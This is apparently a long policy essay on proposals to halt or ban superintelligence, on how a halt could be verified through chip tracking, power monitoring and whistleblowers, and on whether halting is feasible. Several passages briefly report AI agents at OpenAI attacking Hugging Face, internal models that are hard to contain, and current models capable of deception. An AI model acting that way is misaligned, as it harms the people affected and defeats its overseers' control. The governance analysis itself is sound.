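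The bill that quotes the letter would instead stop the construction of AI data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reported that the moratorium would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it. Companies could still train more capable models in their existing data centres, so the moratorium would slow development without forbidding any kind of system.

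Other proposals would halt development only under certain conditions. In late 2024, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty between at least the United States and China. Members would let development continue until AI came too close to escaping human control, and then halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders. Public bodies such as Britain's AI Safety Institute would decide when AI had come too close. A developer could still go ahead with a general system by showing a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below, say, 0.002% a year, which the group says is the accepted standard for nuclear reactors.

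The condition makes the treaty easier to sign, because nobody would have to stop building advanced AI until the halt began. But nobody knows how to measure the risk from a new AI system to within thousandths of a percent. Once the halt began, a regulator who took the standard seriously would have to refuse everyone, and the treaty would work much like a ban. The institutes might also act too late, since AI researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities.

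### Bans on superintelligence

The conditional treaty would let development continue until someone finds it too dangerous. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 reverses that burden of proof by calling for a ban on development until scientists and the public are satisfied. It doesn't name any country or company, or address enforcement.

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, goes further and calls an international prohibition "the only solution", arguing that no technical one is in sight (*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, 2026). Each member country would stop anyone from developing superintelligence on its territory, and members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried. The United States would start with a ban at home. Miotti gives no date or condition for lifting it. In September, Miotti urged governments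 to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne proposes a British ban on superintelligent AI, followed by a coalition of states. He accepts that Britain cannot solve the problem alone.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill combines a ban with a pause. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the ban would be permanent and would cover any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would apply to advanced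 AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

The pause therefore depends on a government department being ready, and could end before alignment is solved. The ban would remain, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that employees of several AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. The bill would bind only people and companies under American law, though it also directs the government to seek agreements with other countries.

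The most detailed international text is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would forbid any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that AI chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. By the draft's estimate, the well-known Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train a model on that scale again. The idea of an international compute cap goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023),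 which borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons.

A limit on computing is not enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about two years, and would drop below the monitored range in a little over six. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, may have been worth about two years of ordinary progress. So the draft also forbids research that would make general AI systems more capable, though Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

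They set no end date and think the halt might last for decades. It could end once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years and experts agreed that the researchers' methods worked. Ending it would also require strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. Governments could add their own conditions, for example about unemployment or the concentration of power.

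### Rolling back what already exists

Most of these proposals leave today's systems alone. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, even those that would be illegal to train again, and keep running existing chips under supervision. The draft acknowledges that a country that broke the agreement could start a forbidden training run quickly, because it would already have the hardware. If countries had instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others far more time to intervene. Krueger wants to dismantle the chip industry.

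The American bill includes a smaller rollback. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies could not recall a model once people had downloaded its weights, so they would have to delete it while it existed only on their own computers. Rolling back chips is much harder on the economy but easier to complete, since nobody can copy a chip by downloading it.

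The table compares the main proposals for slowing or stopping.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who must obey | Until when | Abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic | 14 days after training each model | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same | Frontier companies in the US | 60 to 90 days at first, longer if an agency decides | No |
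| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | At least six months | While it lasts |
| Conditional treaty | Potentially unsafe training, once loss of control is too close | Member countries, including the US and China | No fixed end | Only once triggered |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Developing systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | Developers in the US | Until a new department has staff and rules | While it lasts |
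| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | Anyone in the US | Permanent | Yes |
| 2025 Statement | Superintelligence | Everyone | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Yes |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research toward superintelligence | Member states, which put pressure on others | Until alignment has a proven record, perhaps decades | Yes |

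### Models that stay inside the company

A company might train a dangerous model and then decide not to release it. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The companies had found some of these models hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Staff were already debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought that training should stop.

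A company that keeps a model internal gives up sales. Doing so prevents some kinds of harm, because criminals without access to the model can't ask it for help with a cyberattack. But it does much less to prevent loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running at OpenAI, not for a customer, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Internal use may be more dangerous than public release. A company that keeps its best model to itself can still use it to build the next one, which Amodei's waiting period would restrict. The waiting period alone would let the company sell a new model immediately, as long as nobody used it to make future models more capable. A rule that applied only before release, like the independent assessment Hinton wants, would restrict release but not this internal research.

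The Statement, the Sanders bill and the MIRI draft would all cover a secret superintelligence, because they forbid its development. A model that a company has trained and then locked away without running is a less clear case. It does no harm while locked away, but someone could steal the weights, or the company could decide to run it when a competitor caught up. Scher and colleagues want countries to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more invasive measures. Abstention from superintelligence should therefore mean not training it.

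This creates a problem for MIRI's November 2025 draft. The draft mainly restricts training, and it warns that this would not be enough once AI could substantially automate AI development. Amodei now says that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of models has been the main cause of faster progress since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, an agreement signed today might also need to limit what people do with the models they already have.

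### AI for medicine

Supporters of a ban often say they don't want to give up medical AI. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins its case by saying that many AI systems are benign. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. The conditional treaty exempts tools built for a single task, such as finding new medicines, and the MIRI draft encourages safe AI made for particular applications.

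A program that predicts which molecules will bind to a protein can't run a company or plan a war, so developing it is compatible with abstaining from superintelligence. But a limit based on computing applies regardless of what a model is for, so a very large model of proteins would need an explicit exemption. Knowledge of biology can also be dangerous even if people keep control of the AI. The American bill would ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", one of which is the ability to help design biological weapons. A tool that designs helpful viruses for gene therapy might have that ability but be unable to take over the world, so any good reasons to restrict it would be unrelated to superintelligence.

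It is harder to say how much medicine would lose. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Nobody knows whether that would take a system able to do the whole job of a medical researcher, including choosing the questions and running the experiments, or whether human scientists using narrow tools could do nearly as well. A system that could do the whole job may also be able to do the job of an AI researcher, and a strict ban would forbid it. If narrow tools are enough, medicine would lose much less. People could at least keep using current general models for medical research, since the MIRI draft allows their continued use and the bill's ban does not cover AI in general.

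### Drawing the line

The word "superintelligence" does not by itself make clear what should not be built. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because the word artificial "makes it sound fake". The American bill needed a more precise definition, which its sponsors seem to have found difficult to write.

When Sanders and Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September, an early summary defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, usually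 defined as AI that equals human reasoning. A model that met Brockman's description could have been illegal under the summary's definition. The definition in the bill they later introduced required a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

Even under the new wording, a prosecutor would have to decide which humans to compare the system with, what counts as a domain, and how many domains make up "most". AI already exceeds people in a growing number of fields, so these decisions could soon affect products on sale. The list of precursor characteristics raises the same difficulty because it also includes the ability to deceive humans. Amodei says that current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable of significant deception. Read literally, that part of the bill would require companies to withdraw models that millions of people use.

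A computing threshold is much clearer, because anyone with the records of a training run can add up the operations. But it is also arbitrary, since neither of the two proposed thresholds marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. They differ by a factor of ten, so a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would be illegal under the MIRI draft but would not count as advanced AI under the Sanders bill. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because the danger point is unknown, and they expect governments to adjust it.

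"Disarmament" and "net zero" are vague too. A country could dismantle every warhead and keep the plutonium, the factories and the physicists, and people would disagree about whether it had disarmed. Governments argue about which emissions net zero covers, and whether planting a forest cancels out a power station's emissions. Negotiators have dealt with this vagueness by limiting things they can count. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and counted every heavy bomber as one warhead although a bomber can carry many more. The rule was inaccurate, but both sides knew what it required. A limit of 10²⁴ operations could work the same way.

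The comparison fails because the consequences of a mistake could be very different. The danger from warheads and carbon dioxide grows more or less gradually, so a country that slightly exceeds its limit makes the world slightly less safe. The first AI system to exceed its limit could be a superintelligence that nobody can stop. The number of operations also measures danger less directly than a count of warheads does, and becomes less reliable as methods improve. These are good reasons to set the limit well below the level that people fear, even though the law would then forbid many models that would never have harmed anyone.

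## Whether a halt could be checked

A limit of 10²⁴ operations is of little use unless each country can tell whether the others are keeping to it. People who think AI risk is a technical problem can therefore grant that not building advanced AI would remove the danger, but argue that no government will stop unless it can see that its rivals have stopped too. If nobody knows how to verify that, the political solution depends on solving a technical problem.

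Whether states and companies would agree to a halt plausibly depends on whether they could check that others had stopped too. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect states to hold back from limiting their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same. Anthropic set a similar condition for itself in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, saying it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

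### Training runs and missile silos

Anthropic expected a halt to be unusually hard to verify. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," it wrote, and their ingredients are general-purpose. Anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. The company noted that the world has verified agreements on other complex technologies, such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but said that building the necessary equipment and trust took decades, which is longer than we have for AI.

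The Straits Times headline *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) made Anthropic's proposal sound more definite than it was. Anthropic had asked only that the world have the option of a pause, and it gave few details of how one would work. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a slowdown "literally impossible", partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Better inspections wouldn't answer that objection, because it is about whether people would be willing to slow down.

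Training runs are harder to detect than missile silos. Silos are large and fixed, so satellites can photograph them and analysts can count them, whereas the chips running a training program could just as well be answering customers' questions. But a large run needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need, and three firms make the high-speed memory. The chips also use a lot of electricity. Ten thousand H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit, draw about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes.

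Goldstein (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the hardware supply chain. He means this as a warning, but inspectors could also use it to decide where to start. They would have trouble finding a training run directly, so they would do better to track the hardware.

### Following the chips

Inspectors would record each advanced chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and see it installed in a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the group that proposed the conditional treaty, think this would work today for new chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, because there are few factories and nobody could yet build a secret one able to make frontier chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart,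 2024) also favours following chips over searching for hidden data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. American export controls restrict who can buy them but don't establish where they end up. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the arrest of a California server dealer on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. In the cases the paper describes, investigators worked out what had happened from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

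A chip could instead help prove where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that engineers have tried a rudimentary version on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own. It estimates that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for the industry. The method can't locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and a sophisticated opponent might fool it.

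They also suggest a much simpler check. An inspector picks a serial number at random and gives the owner a day or two to send that chip to the nearest American embassy. An owner who had smuggled the chip abroad would struggle to get it back in time.

The US could introduce these checks within about a year. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. But the bill is meant for one country policing its own exports. If the United States and China had to check each other, China would be unlikely to trust data from servers run by Nvidia, and American officials would want to see Chinese chipmakers' records. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze this mutual checking.

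### Registering and inspecting data centres

Countries joining a halt would declare their data centres, and inspectors would visit to count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. They think physical access can often make up for missing technology, which would shift some of the difficulty from engineering to diplomacy.

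Inspectors can be deceived even on site. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved replacing real servers that had gone to China with dummies bearing copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors would therefore also have to check that the machines work.

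Undeclared data centres are much harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify buildings that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would account for most of the rest but leave roughly a million chips unexplained.

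Satellites are good at finding sites with at least 10,000 H100 chips, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in its sample. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a government hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips going undetected, although they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

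These sizes matter because they determine how quickly a site could break a limit. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed in practice, 10,000 of them would reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft agreement in three days, a thousand in about a month, and the hundred in the container in less than ten months. Nobody can reliably find a site that small, so nobody can reliably enforce that cap against a government willing to cheat.

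MIRI deliberately set the cap low, so inspectors only have to catch violations large enough to use up the safety margin. But a hidden site with 10,000 chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations in a year, a hundred times the cap, so the margin would have to be large.

### Telling training from ordinary use

MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing AI models, so inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing. Electricity use offers a clue. Chips training a model together all draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Chips answering users have no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

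*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could detect the rhythm of AI training. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise tested still failed at least 87% of the time over a full day, and in small experiments it made training use roughly two to four times as much computing. The study did not involve a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm.

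There is some evidence from real hardware that measurements taken at a chip's power cables can reveal what it is being used for. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 on a test bench and made 930 five-second recordings of it running 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, ordinary AI use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. An inspector would have a harder task, facing a hall with thousands of chips, possibly of several types, and an owner with a reason to interfere.

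Other techniques would read the data passing between chips, or use security features inside the chips to record the chips' work. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine such methods with human sources into six largely independent layers of checking, but for now they expect a determined state could get around the technical layers. Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder approach that avoids looking at anyone's code. Engineers would connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text answers to users but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. This would take only minor changes to existing technology.

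If none of this is good enough, the chips can be switched off. Scher and colleagues' draft requires owners to power down their chips when inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance about how the chips are being used, and inspectors keep confirming that they stay off. The draft cites American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless government inspectors are on site.

Inspectors need no new science to tell that a building is drawing no power. Checking a registered data centre is an unsolved problem only if people want to keep using AI during the halt. As with alignment, the missing knowledge is how to keep the benefits safely. But switching off AI that people and businesses rely on would be very expensive, and governments would be less likely to agree to it. Better meters could therefore make governments more willing to agree to a halt, even if one is possible without them.

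### People who might talk

A secret project also needs people, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, since they need no complex technology. They can't say how well these would work against a state, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests ways to make violations easier to detect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with anonymous reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers' families. Asylum matters most where the government could punish relatives. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they can interview staff at the sites they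 visit under the treaty banning chemical weapons. That treaty also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none ever has, which suggests that a right to inspect may be politically difficult to use.

The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher estimates that tens of thousands could contribute to frontier AI, and a secret project would have to recruit from among them. This may change as AI does more of the work. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. If AI takes over the research as well, a secret project will need fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers who could be encouraged to come forward by offers of asylum for their families.

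### What better methods do to a fixed cap

Even perfect inspection of today's hardware would become less useful as training methods improve. If methods become k times more efficient each year, then after t years a training run at the cap on operations would achieve what would have taken kᵗ times as many operations at the start.

If training efficiency triples each year, the trend cited in MIRI's draft, a fixed cap permits 9 times as much effective training after two years and 243 times as much after five. After five years, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow as much effective training as 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations do today. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to lower it to about 4 × 10²¹, which is less than half the level at which monitoring would begin under the draft. Inspectors would also have to find smaller sites, because a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take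 41, few enough to fit in a couple of server racks.

| Yearly efficiency gain (k) | Effective training after 2 years | After 5 years | Chips then needed for a job that takes 10,000 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 32 times | 313 |
| 3 | 9 times | 243 times | 41 |
| 10 | 100 times | 100,000 times | Less than one |
| 50 | 2,500 times | 312.5 million times | Less than one |

Estimates of k, the factor by which the computing needed for a given capability falls each year, are very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, collects three estimates of roughly 3 to 4, including one by Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, but its author admits that the guess could change from day to day. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares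 models that reached the same capability with different amounts of computing. It also finds a median of around 10, but individual comparisons range from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure for matching a capability that some model already has, which is what a government cheating on a halt would be doing, at least at first.

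So 10 is a reasonable current estimate, but the last rows of the table are hard to believe as forecasts for a world under a halt. All these figures come from years when companies were increasing their spending on chips, data and researchers. Epoch AI points out that gains of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though their designs are not that different.

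Some improvements bring larger gains as training runs grow. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to this one change of design. It finds that a decade of progress may have made very small models only 20 times as efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the field. If so, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from using a few old ones on a larger scale, and a cap on the size of training runs would stop that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which capabilities eventually stagnate once computing stops growing.

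A halt would also leave fewer people doing frontier research. Scher guesses that if this research became a crime, the effort going into it would drop to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, ten years of research under the halt would achieve what one year does now. With k = 3 before the halt, a fixed cap would then allow less than twice as much effective training after five years, instead of 243 times as much. With k = 10, it would allow about three times as much.

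That is probably too optimistic. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so losing nine-tenths of them would reduce progress by less than nine-tenths. The remaining researchers wouldn't need much hardware, either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements used in two leading open models and found that about half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips. The requirements may be higher, because published papers leave out failed experiments and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. But Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

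Better training data also improves efficiency, and strong existing models can help produce it. Epoch AI gives an early example, in which a small model learned from a larger one and kept 97% of its abilities using 3% of the training compute. A halt that let people keep using today's best models would leave this method available.

A halt would therefore lower k, perhaps by a lot, but mainly if it restricted research as well as chips. Restrictions on research are the hardest to check. Scher knows of no way to find every group in the world that has eight chips. His 28 possible methods of checking include searches of computers, monitoring of employees' devices and sting operations. Some of these methods might be worse than the cheating they prevent.

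### Seismographs and safeguards

Nuclear arms control faced a similar difficulty. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to check a ban on nuclear tests. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from explosions in the atmosphere, but the tremors from an underground explosion resemble those from a small earthquake. The scientists proposed about 170 monitoring stations on land and hoped to identify underground explosions down to roughly five kilotons. Within months, data from new American tests suggested that they had been too optimistic.

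Governments then argued about how often foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. They gave up on a full ban and signed the partial one, which left out underground tests and covered the tests that each side could largely detect for itself.

The United States meanwhile paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs, and seismologists became much better at telling explosions from earthquakes. By 1996, when a treaty banning all tests opened for signature, they had largely solved the problem after almost forty years of work. In 2006, the treaty's monitoring stations picked up North Korea's first test, which was smaller than one kiloton. Yet the treaty has still not entered into force, because several countries, including the United States and China, have not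 ratified it.

Safeguards against the secret production of bomb material also took decades to develop. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, relied heavily on inspecting the facilities that countries declared. Avellar and Grunewald note that this reliance contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency now considers a wide range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities. Inspectors who visited only registered data centres could similarly miss secret AI development.

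Governments limited nuclear weapons before verification was perfect by restricting what they could already see, such as tests in the atmosphere and missile launchers visible from space. A comparable agreement on AI could start now with the largest data centres and new chips, using satellites, factory records and inspectors to check compliance. It would miss small hidden sites, which would become more dangerous each year as AI training became more efficient.

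The reply therefore implies that the obstacle to a halt is still partly technical. Governments can't yet be confident that nobody is training a dangerous model on a few thousand hidden chips, and they have no good way to check restrictions on research. But verification is a much more ordinary problem than alignment. Engineers can test a power meter against someone trying to fool it and improve the next version, and a failed test doesn't risk catastrophe. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods to need years of development, which is a serious delay if dangerous AI is close. They think many agreements could be verified sooner if governments allowed enough access.

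The difficulty of verifying a halt also makes AI look more like nuclear weapons, since complete disarmament is hard to verify too. Nobody knows how to prove that a country that once built thousands of warheads hasn't kept ten. AI looks less like climate change, because a country that secretly burns some coal barely affects the climate, so other countries don't need to catch every tonne.

AI differs from nuclear weapons mainly in how fast checking gets harder. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency now counts 25 kilograms as enough to make a weapon. Inspectors have had eighty years to adjust to that reduction. By the lower estimates, the computing needed to train a given AI model falls by a larger proportion in a single year.

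## Inevitability: cannot stop, or will not stop

Even if inspectors could check a halt perfectly, many people would call it pointless because they think somebody will build superintelligence anyway. Sam Altman told The New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. People who call superintelligence inevitable can mean at least four things. Only one of them would make abstention impossible, and AI would then resemble the asteroid that no government in 1900 could have stopped.

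### Four meanings of "inevitable"

They may mean that superintelligence

1. will come whatever anyone does,
2. will come unless people make an unusual effort to prevent it,
3. will come whatever one particular company or country does, or
4. will probably come.

If superintelligence is inevitable, people cannot choose not to build it. It would arrive even if every government agreed to switch off its large data centres and kept to that agreement for decades.

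Someone who says advanced AI will come unless people make an unusual effort to stop it is admitting that the effort might work. Nuclear arsenals and coal-fired power stations will also remain unless governments make an unusual effort to remove them, and people still count disarmament and clean energy as solutions.

Superintelligence will probably come whatever any one company does. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on. But they might not if a treaty required all of them to stop together. Someone who says superintelligence will probably come is predicting what people will choose, and can still think that stopping is possible and worthwhile, just as a doctor may expect a patient to keep smoking and still know that quitting would help.

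Calling superintelligence inevitable also leaves out when it would be built. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay arguing that superintelligence can be stopped, points out that almost anything will happen given enough time, and suggests always stating a number of years. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, it would be 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. Nobody would take that as a reason for governments to launch their missiles now. Likewise, a person can believe that someone will build superintelligence within a thousand years and still think it worth preventing in the next ten.

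### Whether people who will not stop could stop

Philosophers have studied the difference between what people cannot do and what they will not do, mostly in arguments about justice. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) considers the old complaint that socialism asks too much of selfish people. He grants for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. On that assumption, a theory of justice fails if people can't meet its demands, but not merely because they won't.

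Estlund proposes that a person can do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By this test, nobody can draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on demand, although it might happen by luck. But a man can help his neighbour even if he cares so little about her that he is certain never to do it.

If the United States, China and the AI companies in both countries tried to stop training more capable models, and kept trying, they would almost certainly succeed at the largest sites, because switching off a data centre is easy. They might be unable to find every small hidden site, but that limit is separate from their present unwillingness to try.

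Some people cannot bring themselves to try. Estlund mentions men who can't stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. Their colleagues may have to plan around this, but the men are still obliged to treat women equally. Southwood gives a contrasting hypothetical case in *The feasibility issue*, in which the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a phobia of jellyfish that he is unable to try to rescue someone drowning among harmless ones. He would succeed if he tried, yet many people would hesitate to say that he can rescue the person. David Wiens similarly objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that a test assuming people will try ignores whatever keeps them from trying.

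Governments may have something like this phobia about stopping AI. A president who proposed it might lose the support of investors, generals and his own party before he could do anything. If that counts as being unable to stop, then abstaining from AI isn't feasible, but neither is nuclear disarmament. The comparison holds whatever view philosophers take of Phelps, as long as they apply the same view to AI and nuclear weapons.

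Southwood raises another difficulty that matters more here. The members of a group may each be able to do their part but be unable to work together. Humanity has no government that could try to stop AI on everyone's behalf, so Estlund's test is hard to apply to humanity. Whether "we" can stop depends on whether particular companies and states can coordinate. Ending carbon emissions also depends on coordination, because it requires nearly 200 governments to act.

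Feasibility can also be a matter of degree. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. They distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, which rule an outcome out, from soft constraints, such as economic and cultural conditions, which make success less likely. Halting AI development would break no law of nature, but profit and distrust make it less feasible than the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was, and perhaps less feasible than nuclear disarmament. These are soft constraints, so a halt would still be a political problem, though a harder one.

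Estlund calls an institutional proposal worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. He borrows the example of Professor Procrastinate, who has a duty to accept a book review and write it. If he accepts, he will put it off forever, so many philosophers think he should decline. A government might be in the same position. It ought to sign a treaty on AI and enforce it, but if it would sign and then neglect the enforcement, countries that relied on its promise could end up worse off than with no treaty. That is a good reason to reject some treaties, but it doesn't show that the government is unable to keep one.

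### Whose choice it is

People with little influence have to take other people's choices as given. *Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* argues that philosophers should judge feasibility from the standpoint of whoever has to act, because such judgements are supposed to guide action. A donor who wants to reduce AI risk can't close OpenAI, so she may reasonably fund alignment research on the assumption that several companies will keep building advanced AI.

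A single laboratory is in much the same position. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom observes that one actor's extra caution may not help much when several powerful actors have strong incentives to do the dangerous thing.

But small actors are just as unable to stop other dangers. Switzerland can't dismantle other countries' nuclear weapons, so it has built enough shelter places for its whole population. The Netherlands can't stop the rest of the world from burning coal, so it strengthens its sea defences. A Swiss official could say about nuclear war, as the donor says about AI, that no amount of political will at home would remove the danger.

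All governments acting together could end nuclear arsenals, carbon emissions and frontier AI development, but no single donor could end any of them. AI looks different from the other two only if someone assumes a different decision-maker for it. Hinton did this in 2023 when he described climate change as though all of humanity were deciding what to do, and AI as though America were deciding and China's decision were already fixed.

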